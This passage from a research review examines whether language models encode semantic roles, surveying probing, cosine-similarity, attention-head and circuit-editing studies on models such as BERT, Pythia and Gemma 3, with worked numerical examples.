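Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle with the motion that the construction adds. But most of the wrong answers are in the fourth column, and these can't be attributed to the construction because the models also failed with "throw". The wording of the question may have caused these errors. It asks whether something "is moving", but most of the sentences describe past events, so "no" can be literally correct. Only 11–13% of the answers from these four models show the pattern that points to a problem with the construction.

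The last column probably overstates the models' ability, though, because the sentences include verbs like "fling" and "chuck", which already mean that something moves. GPT-4 most often changed its answer on "steal", "eat", "tie", "smash" and "separate", where the verb alone doesn't imply movement. This is consistent with GPT-4 relying more on the verb than on the pattern. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

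*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) includes caused motion among its inference problems, with examples such as "He pushed the broken car into the garage" and "They rolled the log into the river". "Push" and "roll" suggest movement by themselves, so a model could get these right without learning anything from the construction. The foam sentence is a harder test because "sneeze" doesn't suggest movement.

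*CxMP* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models know who did what. It has about 43,000 pairs, which GPT-5 helped write by filling in templates. For sentences about a change of state, it tests whether a model can tell which participant caused the change and which one underwent it. For constructions with two participants, it also includes versions with their positions swapped. A model that picks the same participant both times, because that one seems the more likely cause, will get one version wrong. But the swap alone doesn't catch a model that always picks the first noun, because the cause comes first in both versions of a sentence like "Nancy sliced the tire open."

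## Semantic roles inside the network

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models answer or predict. A model can answer correctly by using a shortcut or incorrectly by misreading the question, so several research groups have looked for semantic roles in the network's internal activity instead. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, classifiers given this activity could barely detect whether two sentences had the same agent. In another, a classifier identified a noun's role about 98% of the time.

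### Closer to the opposite event

The low score comes from Denning and colleagues, who asked in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* whether learning to predict words is enough to learn roles. They therefore chose models with no further training on human feedback: BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They compared each of their 94 plain sentences with four variants. For "The lawyer saved the author", these were:

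| Variant | Same event? | Same grammar? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Yes | Yes |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Yes | No |
| The author saved the lawyer. | No | Yes |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | No | No |

If a model's representation of a sentence mainly reflects the event, the original should be closer to its passive than to the swapped version.

The researchers needed one list of numbers to stand for each sentence. In a left-to-right model, only the last symbol can draw on the whole sentence, so they used the activity at the full stop. For BERT they used a special symbol at the start of the input, which researchers often treat as a summary of the sentence. They compared two lists, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

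similarity = (u·v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two lists that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

All four models represented the original sentence more like the swapped sentence than like the passive. Denning and colleagues estimate that this holds for at least 95% of such sentences in BERT and for 77–91% in Llama 2. The pattern appeared across layers and when they averaged the activity over all the words.

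People did the opposite. In the study, 117 students rated pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), with unrelated pairs mixed in to hide the purpose. They rated the passive as much closer to the original than the swapped sentence was. They rated the swapped sentence as no closer to the original than "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which changes the words, the grammar and the roles.

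### Why overall similarity can mislead

A cosine compares whole lists, so it mostly reflects whatever takes up the most room in them. Suppose a network represented each sentence with three numbers, one for its words, one for its voice and one for its roles:

| Sentence | Words | Voice | Roles | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.43 |
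| The author saved the lawyer. | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.86 |

The swapped sentence is twice as close as the passive, although the last number identifies the roles perfectly. The next layer can use that number and ignore the other two, so low overall similarity doesn't show that a model can't use the roles.

Denning and colleagues chose the measure partly because they think roles should be a main component of any humanlike representation of a sentence. In their view, a representation that barely reflects roles differs from ours even if it contains the role information. Another reason is that other researchers compare these whole patterns with human brain activity. If the patterns hardly reflect roles, any match with the brain probably comes from something else.

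They also list ways the measure could miss roles. A small subset of the numbers might encode them, as in the invented example. The network might also encode them in a form that simple tools can't detect, or at a position other than the full stop. The comparison with people is uneven too, because only the students were asked to judge similarity.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to rebuild a sentence using only a language model's activity at the full stop. It rebuilt every sentence like "The captain helped the baker" exactly, in all seven language models they tried, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. Confusing the captain with the baker would have counted as an error, so the activity at the full stop contains enough information to work out who helped whom.

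They then tried to reproduce the network's activity at the full stop with a formula that pairs each word with a position. On sentences with varied grammar, the formula worked much better when positions were counted from both ends of the sentence than when they were grammatical, such as subject. The activity at the full stop therefore seems to reflect mainly word order.

This fits the result for the lawyer and the author. The passive and the swapped sentence both reverse the order of the two nouns, but the swapped sentence keeps all the other words in place.

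### One attention head in BERT

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for roles in parts of the network instead of the whole pattern. They used sentences with three arguments, such as "The man gave the milk to the woman", in twelve constructions. Some were passive, some changed the order of "the milk" and "the woman", and some began with "It was", as in "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction appeared with the man giving and with the woman giving. With 50 sets of words, this made 1,200 sentences.

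Overall similarity again depended mostly on grammar. Llama 2 and Persimmon represented sentences with the same roles as more alike only when the sentences differed in one grammatical feature, such as voice. When the sentences differed in two or three, sharing the same roles made no difference. People as a group rated sentences with the same roles as more alike in every case, though about 30% of them didn't do so for pairs that differed in one or two features.

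The researchers next trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same roles, using the difference between their representations. They repeated this for all 66 ways of holding back two of the twelve constructions for testing. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5. The best layer, in GPT-2 small, averaged between 0.59 and 0.67, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions they held back. So this classifier had learned something about particular constructions, not a general marker of who gave.

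The attention heads did better. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the researchers recorded the attention weights between the verb and the nouns, then trained the same kind of classifier on them. Several heads scored well, and the best reached an accuracy of 0.79. Its accuracy fell only from 0.80 for sentences with no differences in these grammatical features to 0.78 for those with three. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most of the constructions, whichever came first.

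This is the strongest evidence in the study that a model trained only to predict words separates roles from grammar. It covers only BERT, because the method requires a model in which words can draw on later words. Denning and colleagues didn't switch the head off to see whether BERT's predictions changed, so the study leaves open whether the model relies on that head.

### The doctor and the lawyer

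The high score comes from Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, who tested much larger models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They built sentences in groups of four, in which one noun is the agent or the patient and comes first or second. After each sentence they added the question "Who treated someone?" and the start of an answer, "The". They then compared the probabilities of the two nouns as the next word:

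log-odds = ln [P(doctor) ÷ P(lawyer)]

A positive value means the model favours the doctor as the one who did the treating. Here is one group, from one of the three models:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 0.99376 | 0.00016 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 0.99543 | 0.00023 | +8.37 |
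| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 0.26712 | 0.72611 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 0.08452 | 0.90863 | −2.38 |

The model names the right person all four times. The first-noun shortcut would have failed on both passives.

The model's confidence is much higher when the doctor does the treating. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the model being more confident when naming an agent than when ruling out a patient. But "The lawyer treated the doctor" has the same grammar as "The doctor treated the lawyer", and the right answer in both is the agent. The difference must therefore come from the nouns, most likely because a doctor treating a lawyer is more plausible than the reverse.

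We can roughly estimate each influence if we assume that the two add up. In the active sentences, the preference for the doctor regardless of grammar is the average of the log-odds, (8.75 − 2.38) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.2, and the effect of the grammar is half their difference, (8.75 + 2.38) ÷ 2 ≈ 5.6. For the passives, the preference for the doctor is 3.7 and the effect of the grammar is 4.7. Grammar has the larger effect in both, but not by much in the passive. If the preference for the doctor had been 5, the model would have chosen the doctor as the one giving treatment in "The doctor was treated by the lawyer".

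Over the whole test, Qwen3.6-27B answered such role questions correctly 79.0% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 88.3%, and Gemma 3 27B 99.0%.

### What a probe can read, and where

Dawlah and colleagues then trained probes to read the noun's role from the activity at the end of the sentence. They were especially interested in a small part of that activity, which other researchers had proposed as a way to see what a model is processing. For each word in the vocabulary, those researchers had found a direction in the activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word. Listing the most active directions gives a rough readout in words. Dawlah and colleagues wanted to know whether this readout contains only "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat", or also information about who treated whom.

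| Activity the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The part readable as words (16 directions) | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Everything except the part readable as words | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

A probe identifies semantic roles less well from the part of the network's activity that can be read as words than from a random part of the same size. Removing the readable part from the full activity barely reduces the probe's performance. More flexible probes gave similar results.

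The probe's 98% accuracy is impressive because neither word order nor voice alone determines the role. The doctor comes first in both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" but is the agent only in the first, and half the passives have the doctor as agent. A linear probe adds up separate signals, and no sum of one signal for order and another for voice gives the right role in all four combinations of the two. The network must therefore have combined them by the end of the sentence.

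However, these probes were trained and tested on the same pair of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28.3%. A score so far below 50% means the signal the probe had learned was systematically reversed for the new pair. They attribute the reversal to how they set up the probe. Whatever the cause, the 98% shows that the network distinguishes the two events for nouns the probe was trained on, but not that it has a general marker for "agent".

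Reading the activity at the noun gave better transfer, between 59.4% and 64.4% for new pairs. These scores are stronger than they look, because even a perfect probe at the noun would score about 75% on sentences like these. In a left-to-right model, the representation of "doctor" is identical in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", since the words up to that point are the same. A probe at the noun therefore performs at chance when the noun comes first.

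To test whether the models need the part readable as words, Dawlah and colleagues removed its ten strongest directions and asked the role questions again. Removing them at the noun in Gemma 3 27B lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 74.0%, while removing random directions lowered it very little. The model could still tell which participant fitted a professional description (92.0%). Removing the ten directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

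So Gemma 3 27B needs something at the noun that the probes didn't detect as a role. One guess is that it needs a label it can use at later words to locate the right noun. Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage, and Gemma 3 12B also got worse at the other task, which makes its result hard to interpret. Gemma 3 27B may have behaved differently because it is bigger than the 12B model or because it is the only one trained to follow instructions.

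### How much comes from predicting words

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi compared pretrained networks with untrained ones of the same design to find out how much role information pretraining supplies. They trained transformers of four sizes on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested them on QA-SRL, the dataset that records roles as questions. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", the model must mark the words that answer it. The score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap with the correct answer.

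| Transformer parameters | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Share from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

"Random" is a network that never learned to predict words. "Frozen" is a pretrained network whose layers stay fixed while a simple output layer learns the task, and "fine-tuned" is one in which everything can change. The last column is

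(frozen − random) ÷ (fine-tuned − random)

For the largest model, the share is 18.6 ÷ 39.7 ≈ 0.47, so pretraining alone covered nearly half the gap between the random network and the fine-tuned one. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that semantic roles emerge only partly from predicting words. The share shrinks as models get bigger because fine-tuning helps bigger models more, even though the gain from pretraining rises from 12 to 19 points.

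"Frozen" is a generous name for that condition. Griffiths and Musolesi let the table of word representations keep learning, because the test separates question and sentence with a symbol that meant nothing in pretraining. In the smallest model, this table holds about nine-tenths of all the parameters. They therefore ran a stricter version in which only that separator and the output layer could learn:

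| Transformer parameters | Random | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.4 | 23.9 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 27.4 | 27.9 | +0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 27.8 | 30.5 | +2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 28.0 | 31.6 | +3.6 |

Only the two larger models gained reliably, and by about 3 or 4 points instead of 18 or 19. The true gain is probably between the two versions' results, since a network that can adjust only one symbol may have trouble processing the question at all. I put more weight on the finding that pretraining supplies some role information, and more in larger models, than on either number.

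The test also uses ordinary text, in which Mahowald and colleagues found that readers could usually guess the agent without grammatical cues. It has no sentences with the agent and patient swapped, so a high score wouldn't have shown that a model can tell whether the doctor or the lawyer is the agent.

### From present to used

A probe can't show that a model uses what it contains, so other researchers changed the activity and watched the output. Verb agreement is the clearest case. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" in Pythia models and measured a gap:

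G = log [P(is) ÷ P(are)]

They called a component *necessary* if the gap nearly vanished when they replaced its activity with an average. They called it *sufficient* if copying its activity from the matching sentence with "keys" moved the prediction towards "are":

sufficiency = (G for "key" − G after copying) ÷ (G for "key" − G for "keys")

Suppose G is +3 for "key" and −3 for "keys", and copying one component's activity from the "keys" case into the "key" case lowers G from +3 to −1.5. That change is 4.5 of the 6-point difference between the two cases, so the component's sufficiency is 75%.

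By these tests, a single attention head and 18 neurons carry most of the agreement signal in the finished Pythia 1B, including in relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training. Its accuracy then stayed high while the mechanism changed, with a different head replacing the two used earlier.

None of these studies found anything as tidy for agents and patients. The closest work on linking a verb to a distant argument is Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", an object such as "her" still has to follow. Kumon and Yanaka copied a model's internal activity from one version into the other and measured how much its prediction of the next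 word changed.

The three attention heads that mattered most in Pythia 1B, out of 128, mattered in seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences beginning "It was", and in 20 sentences from natural text. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the activity of these heads by up to 1.5, the model improved on most of the related minimal pairs in BLiMP, unless its score was already near the top. It also improved on verb agreement when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, which suggests that the heads link words across a structure more generally.

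Kumon and Yanaka changed the strength of the corresponding heads in Gemma 3 1B, but this had only a small effect on its HANS score. The unmodified model scored 52.3%. It scored 54.9% with the heads amplified to 1.5 times their strength and 51.6% with them weakened to 0.8 times. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%, so even the amplified model did little better than that.

The heads may still be important. Few of the HANS traps contain a displaced argument, and a head can register that "liked" already has its object without identifying who was liked. The small model may also fail for reasons that better syntax wouldn't fix, such as a tendency to answer "yes". The overall score can't show whether the amplified model became better at rejecting false conclusions or just slightly less likely to answer "yes".

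In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for specific semantic roles by comparing prompts that call for different ones. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should lead a model to predict a place such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should lead it to predict an instrument such as "truck". For each of the four roles they report in detail, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the measured influence on Pythia 1B's prediction. The components for different roles overlapped little.

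Aljaafari and colleagues also found that a set of components could reach its final form while the model's dependence on it still rose and fell. The set for beneficiaries never met their standard for being indispensable, while the set for instruments became indispensable by step 32 of training. Both roles are easier than agent and patient because a preposition marks them. A model that had only learned which nouns follow "with the" would do well on instruments. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia models hadn't learned agreement even by step 512, so at step 32 the network was probably doing something closer to counting neighbouring words than to assigning roles.

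### Editing a sentence from the inside

McCoy and colleagues came closer to editing who did what. They gave GPT-OSS-20b instructions such as "Convert the following sentence to the present tense", followed by a sentence like "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They then altered the network's activity to attach "polite" to the subject's position instead of the object's. The model responded as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses.

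Two further checks make this good evidence that the model uses structure. Edits based on the sentence's structure worked, while those based only on word order mostly failed. Editing the activity at a single word could still change which word it was but could no longer reliably change its position in the sentence, so information about structure seems to be spread over many words.

The positions in this experiment are grammatical, such as subject and object. The original sentences were all active, so the subject was nearly always also the agent, and the edits don't distinguish subject from agent. A version with passive sentences would separate them.

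Griffiths and Musolesi switched off neurons that responded selectively to agents. In GPT-2 small, this lowered the score on questions about agents by 9.4 points, while switching off random neurons made no difference. In GPT-2 medium, which is about three times larger, the score fell by only 0.8 points. The Pythia models showed the same trend, losing 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and 1.5 at 160 million, and gaining a negligible amount at 410 million.

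The larger models still represent agents, since probes can find roles in them. They probably spread the information so widely that no small group of neurons is essential. Griffiths and Musolesi found that the score on agents in their own largest model rose by 14.4 points after the removal, but that figure comes from a single run with very low starting scores, and I wouldn't rely on it. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that the machinery for agreement in Pythia 1B shrank to a handful of parts during training.

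### Why the studies seem to disagree

Model size explains only some of the difference. Larger models did better under the stricter control in Griffiths and Musolesi's study and on Lee and colleagues' probes for whether a verb fits its arguments. But Denning and colleagues saw no improvement from about 100 million parameters to 8 billion, and Dawlah and colleagues' probes failed on new nouns in models with 27 billion parameters.

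The choice of what to hold back from training matters at least as much. Denning and colleagues tested their classifiers on constructions that weren't in the training data, and mostly got less than 0.6. Dawlah and colleagues got 98% with familiar nouns and at most 64% with new ones. Read this way, the two studies agree fairly well. Both found that the network's activity differs according to who did what, but neither found a strong marker of "agent" that a simple classifier could carry over to unfamiliar material. The exception is the best BERT head, which did carry over to new constructions.

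It also matters which word's activity is examined. The full stop follows every other word, but there is no particular reason to expect roles to be stored there, because at that point the model is predicting how the next sentence begins. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that the full stop holds mostly word order and that structure is spread across the sentence. In Gemma 3 27B, removing part of the activity did damage at the noun but not at the end.

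The last difference is whether the model had a task and, if so, when it received it. Denning and colleagues gave their models bare sentences. GPT-OSS-20b received its instructions before the sentence, so it could compute the structure the task required as it processed the sentence. In Dawlah and colleagues' test, the question came after the sentence, when the model had already computed its representations of the sentence's words. The model could still use all of those representations while producing the answer, and could work out from "treated", "was" and "by" who the agent was. A model that assigns roles only when a task requires them would need to store little more than the words and their arrangement before the question arrives.

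This would explain how Gemma 3 27B can answer 99% of role questions while a probe for roles fails to generalize from one pair of nouns to another. It is a guess, but researchers could test it with the sentences they already have by putting the question before the sentence in half the trials and after it in the other half, then training a probe on some nouns and testing it on others. If the model works out roles on demand, the probe should do much better when the question comes first.
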